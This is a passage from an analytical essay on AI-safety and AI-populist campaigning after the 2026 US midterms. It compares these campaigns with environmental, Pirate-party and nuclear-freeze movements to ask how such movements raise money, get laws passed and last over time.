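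Committees also choose their races, which can make their records look better than they are. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which it had backed a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A committee can get equally impressive figures by attacking politicians who are already in trouble.

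A better comparison is between candidates of the same party. Republicans backed by Leading the Future lost competitive races, and so did most of those backed by Public First. In Florida's 25th district, where the two networks supported opposing candidates, Leading the Future's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican. If AI money had outweighed party, more results should have gone against the national trend.

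Public First's poor record with Republicans is also not as bad as it looks. It supported Rhett Marques in Alabama and Pete Ricketts in Nebraska in their primaries, and both won (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). A small, committed group has the most influence in primaries. By the summer, all but one of the candidates the network had supported that year had won, according to CNBC.

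The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles, is the populists' hardest result to attribute to the Democratic wave. Guardrails Alliance attacked him and two Republicans in a $1.2 million campaign (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). He lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist, so a swing from Republicans to Democrats can't explain his defeat. But Gomez was already vulnerable to challengers from the left, having beaten one by less than three points in 2022. Researchers could test whether the attacks worked by comparing the change in the targets' vote share since the previous election with the change for similar politicians whom nobody attacked.

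### Leicht's predictions after the midterms

Leicht's warning about changing demands has proved only partly right. Some groups now call for a ban on superintelligent AI, a large and stable demand that should still make sense whatever the next model can do. But keeping the demand stable is harder when someone has to write it into law, as Casar's shift from the original bill to a narrower ban suggests.

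He was largely right about visible progress. Opponents of data centres won almost every local vote on election night and could see which projects those votes affected. People worried about AI risk had no comparable victories.

In New York, the fear of looking artificial came true for both sides. In the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) reports that on election night the winner, Micah Lasher, told the two big AI companies behind the money that he would not take his cues from either. Bores still came within a few thousand votes of winning. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits until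 the industry attacked him. Encode campaigns for AI safety laws, so Calvin has a motive to believe the attacks helped Bores, and Public First's $15 million must have helped too.

Leicht also predicted that experts would suffer for the acts of extremists. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted on Pause AI's public chat server, and the group condemned the attack. Yet in the following months membership of Pause AI's British branch rose sharply and more politicians took up AI safety. The attack may have deterred potential allies, but it evidently did not discredit the cause.

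### From data centres to frontier AI

The most important prediction, that other grievances would capture the movement, fits 2026 only loosely. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that Democrats ran advertisements against data centres or technology companies in more than 130 federal and state races, so the other grievances clearly dominated. But most of that movement grew up alongside AI risk campaigners, out of concerns about electricity bills and planning disputes. The campaigners had not built it and then lost control of it. They need to know whether its members would support their demands too.

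Lasher's victory shows how far apart the demands can be. He and Bores both campaigned on AI safety, but only Lasher supported a moratorium on data centres. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote on X that it was not "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have supported Bores, according to a news report on Encode AI's website. Ball saw Bores, the candidate best known for AI safety, as the less threatening of the two. In his victory speech, Lasher promised to protect "our kids, our jobs, our environment", all concerns of the wider backlash.

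In November, 76 per cent of voters opposed a data centre in their area, and a month earlier 58 per cent had opposed companies building superintelligent AI. If both figures described the same electorate, at least 34 per cent of voters (76 + 58 − 100) would hold both opinions. At most 58 per cent would, if everyone against superintelligence also opposed a local data centre. So between 45 and 76 per cent of data-centre opponents probably also oppose building superintelligence. These limits are approximate because the samples and questions differed, and opposing something in a poll takes much less commitment than campaigning against it.

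The motives may matter less if the policies have the same effect. The newly elected Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas have all promised moratoriums on new data centres, according to *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026). All three are centres of the building boom, so moratoriums there would probably slow the industry more than any town's vote could. But a governor who stopped construction because of electricity prices could allow it again once the companies agreed to pay.

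Some populists appear to be taking up safety demands of their own accord. In October the campaign group Guardrails Action warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). In Michigan, Will Lawrence, a co-founder of the youth climate group Sunrise Movement, fought new AI infrastructure in a swing district and declared victory over a Republican incumbent (Sledge 2026, *Lesson From Lansing*). Organisers like Lawrence know how to connect a local grievance with a national cause.

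Many of the winegrowers at Wyhl first objected to fog over their own vineyards. They came to oppose nuclear power in general after a year of lectures and arguments with scientists who had come to live or work among them. An AI researcher who attended a council hearing on a data centre could find a similar audience, though most people there would want to discuss their electricity bills first.

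## Organisations, money and laws that outlast public attention

Residents who have blocked a data centre have little reason to keep meeting, so a campaign built on local anger needs something else to sustain it. American environmentalists faced this problem after 1970 and, without a sizeable party, solved it with annual membership dues, salaried lawyers, and statutes for those lawyers to enforce. The German Greens relied more on state funding and public office. Both movements have lasted about half a century, although both struggled from 2024 to 2026.

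### The long-run effects of Earth Day

Senator Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin conceived Earth Day in 1969 to force the environment into national politics. About one American in ten took part on 22 April 1970, as did some 2,000 colleges and 10,000 high schools. According to *Every Day is Earth Day* (Hungerman and Moorthy, 2021), the big environmental groups did little to promote it, and the central committee mostly sent material to whoever asked. In Albion, Michigan, a geology student, Walt Pomeroy, led a clean-up of a stretch of river that later became a park. The city then opened a recycling centre, and Pomeroy made his career in environmental groups.

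But a town that held a lively Earth Day was probably greener than most to begin with, so its later record can't show what the event achieved. Hungerman and Moorthy got round this by using the weather. Rain keeps people at home, and it falls on a town however much its residents care about pollution. They compared places that were unusually wet that day with places that were unusually dry, using an equation of this form:

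outcome = a + φ × (rain on 22 April 1970 − usual rain on 22 April) + controls + e

The outcome is measured in the same place years later, φ is the effect of each extra unit of rain, the controls cover differences such as region and income, and e is everything else. Americans did not widely celebrate Earth Day again until 1990, so the outcomes below mostly reflect the original event.

| Outcome | Years measured | Change where rain was one standard deviation higher |
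|---|---|---|
| Opposition to environmental spending, among people under 20 in 1970 | 1977–1993 | +0.08 standard deviations |
| Carbon monoxide in the air | 1970–1988 | +0.09 standard deviations |
| Share of births with a congenital abnormality | 1980–1988 | +0.10 to +0.13 standard deviations |

These effects are small. The difference in carbon monoxide is about 4% of the general fall over the period. But rain on other days that April generally made no difference, which suggests that the result comes from Earth Day rather than from some other feature of rainy places. The study found no effect on ozone, which can drift for hundreds of miles and so depends less on what local people do. The effect on carbon monoxide became statistically significant only about five years later, perhaps because the schoolchildren of 1970 had to reach driving age first.

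The link between rain and turnout is less convincing. In a 1973 survey of 1,300 young adults, only 48 remembered joining a demonstration in 1970, and four extra millimetres of rain lowered the share who did by a little under one percentage point. The same amount of rain moved the average attitude of people under 20 by about 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 3. If rain mattered only because it kept people away, each absentee's attitude would have had to move by about five points (0.05 ÷ 0.01), which is impossible on that scale. Either the survey missed most of the lost turnout, since few people would call picking up litter a demonstration, or rain also affected attitudes in other ways, such as by shortening events and reducing local news coverage.

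The study also doesn't capture Earth Day's effects on the country as a whole, including its part in getting laws passed. Still, it qualifies Downs's account of fading attention. Some people who had been at school that spring held slightly different opinions 20 years later, even though the public had stopped talking about Earth Day.

### Members and lawyers

Mass membership came from a rule change as well as public enthusiasm. The Sierra Club, which the naturalist John Muir founded in California in 1892, used to require two members to vet each applicant, but it had dropped that rule by 1960. *Growing the Green Giant* (Coley and Schachle, 2021) gives the club's membership by decade.

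| Year | Members | What happened in the preceding decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 16,066 | Campaigns against dams in the West |
| 1970 | 114,336 | Anyone could join |
| 1980 | 181,773 | Earth Day and the main federal laws |
| 1990 | 629,532 | Reagan's presidency |
| 2000 | 641,679 | Mostly Clinton's presidency |
| 2010 | 605,889 | George W. Bush, then Obama |

The club grew fastest when it had an opponent in the White House. It gained nearly 65,000 members between 1980 and 1981, when Ronald Reagan took office, and another 80,000 the following year. It lost nearly 60,000 when Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush. In Coley and Schachle's analysis of the years from 1960 to 2016, having a Republican president was associated with faster growth, but Republican control of Congress was not. They also found that a 10 per cent rise in American carbon emissions was associated with about 8 per cent more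 members. Emissions are a less plausible cause of growth, because few people follow the annual figures, and emissions and membership could both rise in good economic times, although the model controls for unemployment.

The president's party is also only part of the explanation. High Country News' *Some groups hot, some not* reports that Greenpeace USA fell from 2.5 million members to 1.7 million between 1990 and 1993. For most of that time the president was George H. W. Bush, a Republican who had signed a stronger Clean Air Act. Members seem to respond more to whether a president threatens the environment than to which party he belongs to. If so, dues rise when a group most needs them, which is a great advantage over a party that loses money whenever it loses votes.

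The environmental groups that worked through lawsuits began with much less popular support. Most of the important ones started between 1967 and 1971, mainly with Ford Foundation money, according to *Environmental Law and the End of the New Deal Order* (2015). Within a few years they had delayed the Alaskan oil pipeline, stopped a Disney ski resort in the Sierra Nevada and helped get the pesticide DDT off the American market. Philanthropy Roundtable reports that a Ford grant of $410,000 launched the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had received $2.6 million from the foundation by 1977.

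The Ford Foundation reduced its support for such law firms in 1979, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Environmental Complex*, a conservative critique of the movement. By then the groups had reputations, and Reagan's election soon brought them donors. In 2014 the Natural Resources Defense Council raised $129 million, roughly 50 times what Ford had given it in its first seven years, without adjusting for inflation.

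### Laws that private groups can enforce

Congress created work for these lawyers by passing a series of environmental laws. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 made federal agencies study the environmental effects of their projects. The Clean Air Act followed that December, the Clean Water Act in 1972 and the Endangered Species Act in 1973. President Nixon also created the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1970. In 1975 Nelson, who had conceived Earth Day, said that Americans had "institutionalized" their concern for the environment.

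A law can still lapse in practice if the government stops enforcing it. Section 304 of the Clean Air Act therefore allows citizen suits, in which private citizens or groups can sue a polluter that breaks its limits, or the head of the EPA for failing to do something the law requires. They usually have to give 60 days' notice, and the court can make the other side pay their legal costs. Miller (1983), in *Private Enforcement of Federal Pollution Control Laws Part I*, calls Section 304 the first such provision in a federal statute. By the time he wrote, Congress had put a version of it in every later environmental statute except one on pesticides.

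Opponents objected to this in a memorandum in the 1970 Congressional Record, arguing that Congress had never before assumed that the executive branch would fail to carry out a law. The assumption proved useful, since Adelman and Reilly-Diakun (2021) found in *Environmental Citizen Suits* that environmental plaintiffs sue the federal government far more often than they sue private parties.

A right to sue has little effect unless people are able to use it. Stubbs (2017) explains that citizens at first neglected the power to sue polluters because environmental groups lacked the expertise and resources for complicated cases. It became important later. *The Private Enforcement of Environmental Law*, a critical law review article, argues that the system pays almost nobody but advocacy groups to enforce the law and so subsidises their movement. That may be a fair objection to the policy, but it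 also helps explain why the movement lasted, because the laws helped to fund the groups that defended them in court.

### The climate bill of 2009 and 2010

Money and expertise were not enough to pass a climate law. In 2007 large companies and environmental groups launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). It called for a cap-and-trade system, in which the government limits total carbon emissions and companies buy and sell permits to emit. The House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. The Senate bill needed 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up on it in July 2010.

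*Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) compared this defeat with the health insurance law that the same Congress passed. Health reformers had built a network, Health Care for America Now, whose leading members each had to supply two staff and resources worth at least half a million dollars. When the bill was in danger in early 2010, local groups across the country could press dozens of wavering Democrats to pass it.

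USCAP's members paid $100,000 a year and lent their chief executives for negotiations. The companies could bargain for a bill that suited them and still belong to trade associations that lobbied against it. The environmental groups had no such alternative, so they kept making concessions. They and their allies also spent tens of millions of dollars on advertisements about green jobs, but in May 2009 only 24 per cent of Americans told a pollster they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Opponents said, more simply, that the bill would cost each family up to $3,100 a year.

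Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the groups in USCAP, replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that the strategy had been sound but poorly executed. He wrote that campaigners had also wanted public pressure, but the 2008 election gave them only a brief opening, and a grassroots movement takes years to build. He credited USCAP with getting the bill through the House.

Joe Romm, a climate blogger, argued in Grist that Senate rules explained why health reform passed and the climate bill failed. Democrats had kept the option of passing parts of health reform by budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority, but had ruled it out for climate. Skocpol replied in *Learning from the cap-and-trade debate* that more than two dozen Democratic senators had voted to rule it out. In her view, only pressure from voters in their own states would change their minds,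 and that pressure depended on organisation.

Two bills are too few to settle the matter, especially since health reform did not need Republican votes and offered benefits that people could easily picture. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest American climate law so far, gave each side some support. Democrats passed it by reconciliation with the vice president's tie-breaking vote, as Romm's argument would suggest. It contained subsidies and no cap on carbon, which fits Skocpol's advice to offer families something they can see.

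### Public funding and office in Germany

Public funding and a presence in state politics can also help a party survive a bad election. Germany gives public money to any party that wins at least 0.5 per cent of the vote in a federal election, so the western Greens kept an income after they lost their federal seats in 1990. They also still had members in state parliaments and ministers in some state governments. Joschka Fischer returned as environment minister of Hesse in 1991. Jürgen Trittin was a minister in Lower Saxony from 1990 to 1994, and later negotiated Germany's exit from nuclear power as federal environment minister.

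| Milestone for the German Greens | Year | Years since founding |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation, and first seats in a state parliament | 1980 | 0 |
| First federal seats | 1983 | 3 |
| First state government | 1985 | 5 |
| First federal government | 1998 | 18 |
| Renewable Energy Act | 2000 | 20 |
| Nuclear phase-out law | 2002 | 22 |
| Last reactors close | 2023 | 43 |

The timeline is similar when counted from the founding of the Tasmanian party in 1972. The first green entered a national parliament seven years later, in Switzerland. A green party in western Europe first held national office for more than a brief period after 23 years, in Finland.

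The phase-out law banned new nuclear plants and limited how much more electricity each existing one could produce, based on a working life of about 32 years. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. After the Fukushima accident a few months later, parliament voted in June 2011 by 513 to 79 to close them all by the end of 2022, although the Greens had been out of federal office since 2005. Without the accident many reactors would probably still be running, but Merkel could change course quickly because a plan for closing them already existed and the companies had once agreed to it.

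Germany's last three reactors shut in April 2023, after a government that included the Greens kept them running for a few extra months during the gas shortage. Friedrich Merz, chancellor since 2025, calls the phase-out a mistake. Reversing it would be difficult and very expensive even if the law changed, because the companies have been dismantling the plants.

### Green losses and reversals, 2024 to 2026

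The German Greens' vote fell from nearly 15 per cent in 2021 to 11.6 per cent in the February 2025 federal election, and they left the government. Austria's Greens dropped from 13.9 to 8.2 per cent in 2024. Ireland's Greens went from 12 seats to one, and Belgium's French-speaking Greens from 13 to three. All four parties had been in national government, where voters could blame them for the cost of climate policy when prices were high.

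Governments also weakened environmental policy. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law to halve the use of pesticides, the EU twice postponed its rules on imports linked to deforestation, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed to soften the ban on new petrol cars from 2035. In the United States, Republicans used reconciliation in July 2025 to end or shorten most of the 2022 subsidies for wind, solar and electric cars, although much of that money had gone to Republican districts. In February 2026 the EPA revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, the legal basis for its climate rules.

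The older American statutes have held up better than the subsidies. The Clean Air Act passed the Senate unanimously in 1970, before the parties divided over the environment, and no one since has had the votes to repeal it. A president who wants to weaken it has to go through the EPA's rule-making process and then defend the result in court. Environmental groups challenged the February decision within days, though they may lose. Staff cuts at the agency also do harm that a lawsuit can't easily repair.

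In Europe, green parties secured a law and climate funding in their last months in government. In June 2024 Austria's green environment minister, Leonore Gewessler, defied her conservative coalition partners and cast the vote that the EU's Nature Restoration Law needed to pass. Her party was out of government within a year, but the law remained in force. In March 2025 Germany's incoming chancellor, Friedrich Merz, needed a two-thirds majority in the outgoing parliament to borrow more, and the defeated Greens gave him the votes in return for €100 billion for climate spending.

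Some of the parties recovered quickly. Cem Özdemir kept Baden-Württemberg for the Greens in March 2026 with about 30 per cent of the vote, and the Green Party of England and Wales more than doubled its membership in the autumn of 2025.

The Sierra Club did much worse than its history would predict. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the club had lost about 60 per cent of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019, after years of internal disputes and layoffs. A hostile US president evidently doesn't attract members to a group that is arguing over its purpose.

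### What the AI campaigns have built

*Where is the AI safety movement?*, published in Waging Nonviolence in June 2025 by the research group Social Change Lab, listed what social movements need and concluded that no mass movement on AI existed. It described activism in general as short of money. Since then, people worried about AI have gained a good deal of election money, but much less of the other things a movement needs.

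In 1992, the Sierra Club had more than 640,000 members in 386 local groups and an annual budget of $35 million, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Green' Groups Need Deeper Grass Roots*. That budget would be worth about $80 million today. Pause AI, probably the best-known membership group on AI risk, has branches in several countries. Its British branch grew quickly in the autumn of 2026, but its American branch had only a handful of paid staff in 2025. ControlAI and the Center for AI Safety have professional staff but work mainly through research, lobbying and publicity, and do not depend on local branches.

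The election committees are far richer. Gage reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November 2026. Committees on the safety and populist side spent $44.4 million of this, and those on the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the safety network. Some of that gift paid for the committees' spending, so the $40 million and the $44.4 million should not be added together. The gift equals 90 per cent of the $44.4 million, but Anthropic's share of that spending must be lower, because the other committees raised money of their own.

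Guardrails Alliance, which AI workers and unions launched in June, comes closest to having a base of its own, but it is small. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the group announced $1.65 million in new donations in mid-October, while Public First gave $3 million to a single committee supporting the California candidate Scott Wiener.

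Election spending also produces little that lasts. A television advertisement is useless after the election, but a local organiser hired for the same money would still know the names of a few hundred volunteers.

### Dependence on a few donors

The litigating groups show that a movement can begin with one rich donor and outgrow it. The Ford Foundation's wealth came from a carmaker, and the groups it financed campaigned for cleaner air. But the foundation was independent of the Ford Motor Company and sold its last shares in the company in 1974. Anthropic, by contrast, gives directly and develops the technology that the campaigners want governments to restrain.

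A law professor quoted by the Rockefeller Archive Center warned in 1958 that "the power to pay means power to control". The Ford Foundation exercised some control over the law firms it funded by having former presidents of the American Bar Association review their cases. Anthropic could influence the groups it funds without giving them instructions, because a group that hopes for another grant can see that a transparency law is a safer demand than a pause in AI development.

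USCAP is a closer parallel than Ford, because the companies in it also had a stake in the rules. Anthropic may sincerely want strict regulation, and many of its employees worry about catastrophe. It could still oppose a particular bill, or stop giving, and remain profitable. If it stopped giving, Public First would lose its main source of money. The industry's own network, Leading the Future, shows how quickly donations can stop. It reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, and Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew $25 million after pressure from technology workers.

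Other donors reduce the movement's financial risk less than their number suggests, because some of their wealth also depends on AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has financed many AI safety groups, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Donors who work at AI companies hold much of their wealth in those companies' shares. A fall in the value of AI companies could therefore cut most of the movement's income at once, in the same year that public interest in AI declined.

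It is too early to call this a permanent weakness, because Ford's grants lasted about a decade and Anthropic's have lasted less than a year. What the groups do between elections will be better evidence. If Public First and its allies use 2027 to recruit members who pay even $20 a year, they will be following the environmental groups' example. If they go quiet until the next campaign and then ask Anthropic for another $40 million, they will still depend on the same company.

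### AI laws as lasting institutions

Several AI laws now create some of the machinery that kept environmental law working. The table covers four of the most important.

| Law | Public body | Reporting duty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | AI Office in the European Commission, and national authorities | Developers of the most powerful models report serious incidents | Regulators; individuals can complain to them |
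| California SB 53 (2025) | No new regulator; reports go to the state's emergency office | Large developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | State attorney general; employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Large developers report safety incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general |
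| California SB 243 (2025) | None | Operators of companion chatbots report each year on suicide prevention, from 2027 | Anyone injured by a violation can sue |

Reporting duties may be the most useful of these to campaigners. In 1986, after a chemical leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, Congress made American factories publish their releases of toxic chemicals every year. Local groups have had new figures to show journalists ever since, even in years without an accident. Incident reports on AI could help campaigners in the same way if states publish enough detail.

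Only the chatbot law gives injured members of the public a right to sue, and it addresses a concern of the wider AI backlash. Lawsuits over children's safety can also rely on older laws. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general brought consumer-protection claims against OpenAI over harm to minors.

A citizen-suit provision would be harder to write for AI risk. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that environmental plaintiffs in federal court must show a concrete injury of their own, which a person living beside a polluted river can usually do. Nobody can yet show an injury from a loss of control over AI, and a lawsuit filed after it happened would come too late. State courts can be more flexible, so a state could let residents sue an agency that failed to inspect a safety plan on time, without having to prove that the plan was dangerous.

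Government bodies that were not created by statute are the easiest to abolish. Britain set up its AI Security Institute by ministerial decision, so a minister could close it without a vote in parliament. The US government's Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October 2026. It has commissioned a report on risks that include losing control of AI models, and ordered work on a system for reporting incidents. If it rests on presidential authority alone, the next president could end it as easily as Trump ended Biden's order.

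### Decades for the greens, years for AI

An AI party founded in 2026 that advanced as quickly as the German Greens did would win national seats in 2029, enter government in 2044 and pass its first major law in 2046. Jacob Coxon's warning concerned the end of this decade. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in October that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help, was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, his earlier estimate. Hashim and Irwin also report that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel knew someone at Anthropic who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months.

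These are the opinions of people inside one company, and Patel complained that they should publish their evidence. Automated research would also not be a catastrophe in itself. But if Clark is even roughly right, a party is too slow for people who want to influence the shift to automated research.

American environmentalists got a major law only eight months after Earth Day, when Nixon signed the Clean Air Act. But Congress had already passed weaker laws on air pollution in 1955, 1963 and 1967, so its staff knew what had failed. AI campaigners have a few years of similar experience from California, New York and Brussels. Earth Day's effect on public opinion is a less useful precedent for them, because it was strongest among schoolchildren, who took years to become voters and drivers.

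Writing about the 2010 bill in Grist's *Beyond baby steps*, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben argued that half a health reform still helps some patients, but a small price on carbon no longer does much about a problem with a deadline. People who expect dangerous AI by 2030 could say the same about incident reports. Skocpol observed, however, that even a flawed law is hard to undo and gives reformers something to build on. A reporting office that exists in 2027, for example, could receive stronger powers within weeks of a serious accident.

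A movement that warns of a short deadline may also lose supporters when the date passes, a risk the greens mostly avoided. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. He was wrong, but environmentalism survived because people could still see and smell pollution. Someone who joined Pause AI because of a warning about 2030 may leave in 2031 if nothing has happened, even if the danger has only been postponed. Campaigners who trust the short forecasts have the same reason Pooley gave for putting off the slow work of recruiting and training members. If the forecasts are wrong, these campaigners could reach 2031 without a strong law or an organisation able to win one.

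## Movements that rose and faded: Pirate parties and the nuclear freeze

The Pirate parties and the American nuclear freeze campaign both rose and faded, and both are closer to AI in subject than environmentalism is. The Pirate parties, which spread from Sweden after 2006, campaigned on copyright, privacy and digital rights. The freeze campaign of the early 1980s tried to prevent a catastrophe that had never happened. At their height, both movements had far more support than AI risk campaigners have had so far. They lost most of it within a few years, although one Pirate party still has a sizeable group in its national parliament.

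### The rise of the Pirate parties

Rick Falkvinge founded the Swedish Pirate Party on 1 January 2006 by putting up a website. He wanted to legalise non-commercial file sharing, shorten copyright and protect online privacy. That May, Swedish police raided the servers of The Pirate Bay, a site for finding free copies of films and music. The party gained over 1,400 members in two days, but it won only 0.6 per cent of the vote in the general election that September.

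The Swedish Pirate Party broke through after a Stockholm court convicted the men behind The Pirate Bay on 17 April 2009. Its membership grew from 15,000 to 40,000 in a week, and seven weeks after the verdict it took 7.1 per cent of the Swedish vote for the European Parliament and won a seat. A poll shortly before the election had put its support at nearly 22 per cent among people under 30.

At the next general election, in September 2010, the party got 38,491 votes, though it had about 50,000 members a year earlier. Membership was free, and while some members were too young to vote, many who had joined in anger at the verdict evidently voted for someone else.

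The German party rose more slowly and fell almost as fast. It entered its first state parliament in 2011, in Berlin, where all 15 of its candidates won seats. Within eight months it had 45 seats in four states, and in 2012 it reached 13 per cent in one national poll. Journalists had already begun comparing it to the early Greens. By 2017 the party had lost all 45 seats.

| Country | Breakthrough | Best national election | Latest national election |
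|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 7.1%, 1 seat (European Parliament, 2009) | 0.65%, no seats (2010) | 0.11%, no seats (2026) |
| Germany | 8.9%, 15 seats (Berlin, 2011) | 2.2%, no seats (2013) | 0.03%, no seats (2025) |
| Iceland | 5.1%, 3 of 63 seats (2013) | 14.5%, 10 seats (2016) | 3.0%, no seats (2024) |
| Czech Republic | 10.8%, 22 of 200 seats (2017) | 10.8%, 22 seats (2017) | 9.0%, 18 seats (2025) |

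Iceland's Pirates benefited from anger at the political class after the country's banks collapsed in 2008. Their calls for open government and direct democracy appealed to people with no interest in file sharing, and they led the polls for about a year before the 2016 election. They won six seats in each of the next two elections and lost them all in 2024.

### Why most of them collapsed

The Pirates met several of the conditions that had helped green parties. Their voters were young, and all four countries use proportional representation. Sweden also held a European election within weeks of the verdict, and voters felt freer to support a small party in that election.

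Established parties took up some of the Pirates' demands. Just before the 2006 election, the Swedish Greens changed their copyright policy, and both candidates for prime minister said that file sharing by young people should not be illegal. Meguid's theory predicts this would hurt a new party. But the Pirates had their best result three years later, so the adoption of their demands by other parties can't be the main reason they collapsed.

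The Pirate parties more likely faded because their grievance weakened. Spotify launched its music service in Sweden in 2008 and Netflix arrived in 2012, so people could legally get much of what they had been copying for a small monthly fee. Politicians also dropped some of the measures that had angered the Pirates. Germany repealed a 2009 law on blocking websites without ever applying it, and in 2012 the European Parliament rejected ACTA, a treaty against counterfeiting and piracy that had drawn street protests across Europe.

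Surveillance had not gone away, though. In June 2013, three months before the German federal election, Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting communications on a huge scale, including in Germany. The timing favoured a party founded to defend online privacy, but the Pirates got only 2.2 per cent of the vote.

By then many Germans had stopped taking the Pirates seriously. The party let in almost anyone who applied, distrusted strong leaders and had no settled position on most subjects beyond the internet. Its new legislators had little political experience and argued with one another in public. The Greens had quarrelled just as bitterly in the 1980s, but they had a broad programme, and protest movements kept bringing them new people. In 2013 they were also an obvious alternative for young voters who cared about privacy and were tired of the Pirates.

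### Why the Czech party lasted longer

Czech voters of that kind had fewer alternatives. Green parties are weak in most ex-communist countries, as Grant and Tilley found, and the Czech Greens had lost all their seats in 2010. The Pirates could therefore become the main party of young urban liberals, a role the Greens already had in Germany.

The Czech Pirates also had more time to prepare. Founded in 2009, they won their first seats in the national parliament in 2017, with a campaign that focused more on corruption and transparent government than on copyright. A party member, Zdeněk Hřib, became mayor of Prague the next year. The party has stayed small, which probably makes its members easier to keep in order. It had 1,149 members in 2026, compared with about 35,000 in the German party at its peak.

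The Czech Pirates nearly disappeared from parliament in 2021, when they ran on a joint list with a party of mayors and local politicians. Czech voters can mark the candidates they prefer, and their choices gave the mayors' party 33 of the list's 37 seats. The Pirates still joined the government, and their leader, Ivan Bartoš, was responsible for a new online system for building permits. It worked so badly that the prime minister dismissed him in September 2024, days after the party had fallen from 99 seats to 3 in regional elections. The Pirates left the government, chose Hřib as leader and recovered to 18 seats in parliament a year later, some of which went to Greens on their list.

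The party survived largely by becoming a general liberal party that also cares about the internet. A party founded on AI risk could try the same, but its voters would then expect it to spend most of its time on other subjects.

### The Party for the Animals

The Dutch Party for the Animals has kept closer to its original purpose. Activists founded it in 2002. It has held seats in the national parliament since 2006, though never more than six of the 150. In October 2025 it won 2.1 per cent of the vote and three seats.

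This is almost exactly the share that left the German Pirates with no seats in 2013. A Dutch party needs only about 0.67 per cent of the national vote for a seat, so it can survive a bad election. But the voting system can't be the whole reason, because the Swedish Pirates' best national result, 0.65 per cent, would have narrowly missed a seat even in the Netherlands, and the German party's latest result would not have come close.

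The party's issue has also stayed unresolved. Large Dutch parties can promise bigger cages or shorter journeys to the slaughterhouse, but they are unlikely to call for an end to intensive livestock farming in one of Europe's biggest meat-exporting countries. People who want it to end have no other party to support, and they are loyal enough to join this one. It had over 33,000 members in 2026, and the number was rising.

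Even so, it had to take positions on other subjects. In June 2025 most members at a party congress voted for higher defence spending, and some opponents left to found a rival party, Peace for Animals, which won no seats that October. An AI party in the Netherlands would need about 70,000 votes for its first seat, and would sooner or later have to take a position on defence too.

### The nuclear freeze campaign

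In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher, proposed that American peace groups call on both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Several of the groups had wanted the United States to stop building them on its own. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, recounts how the new demand appealed to people who would never have supported American disarmament. Organisers put the campaign's headquarters in St Louis, in the middle of the country, to help it look respectable.

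The campaign became urgent under Ronald Reagan, who began a large nuclear build-up in 1981 and whose administration included people who talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people gathered in New York for the largest political rally in American history up to then. That autumn ten states voted on the freeze, and only Arizona rejected it. About a third of the American electorate could vote on it, either in these states or in local votes held at the same time. Polls in 1982 and 1983 found that, on average, 72 per cent of Americans supported a freeze and 20 per cent opposed it.

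Some of this support was shallow. *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a study by the historian Henry Maar, cites a Newsweek poll from the spring of 1982 in which 60 per cent favoured a freeze but 43 per cent had not heard of the campaign for one. Supporting the ballot measures also required very little of voters. Unlike a town voting to block a data centre, a state had no power to freeze the Soviet arsenal, and California's measure only required the governor to write to the president. It passed by 52 to 48 per cent, although Reagan campaigned against it. Two years later he carried all nine states that had voted for the freeze.

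### What Congress did with it

At first the campaign seemed to have power in Washington. In December 1982 Congress held up money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the freeze with the first successful rebellion in American history against a major weapons programme.

In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. It left the American and Soviet governments to decide when and how to begin. The following week Congress approved money for the MX missile. Maar concludes that many members supported the idea of a freeze but were not committed to it. They had given their constituents the vote they asked for without having to give anything up. The Senate rejected the resolution that autumn.

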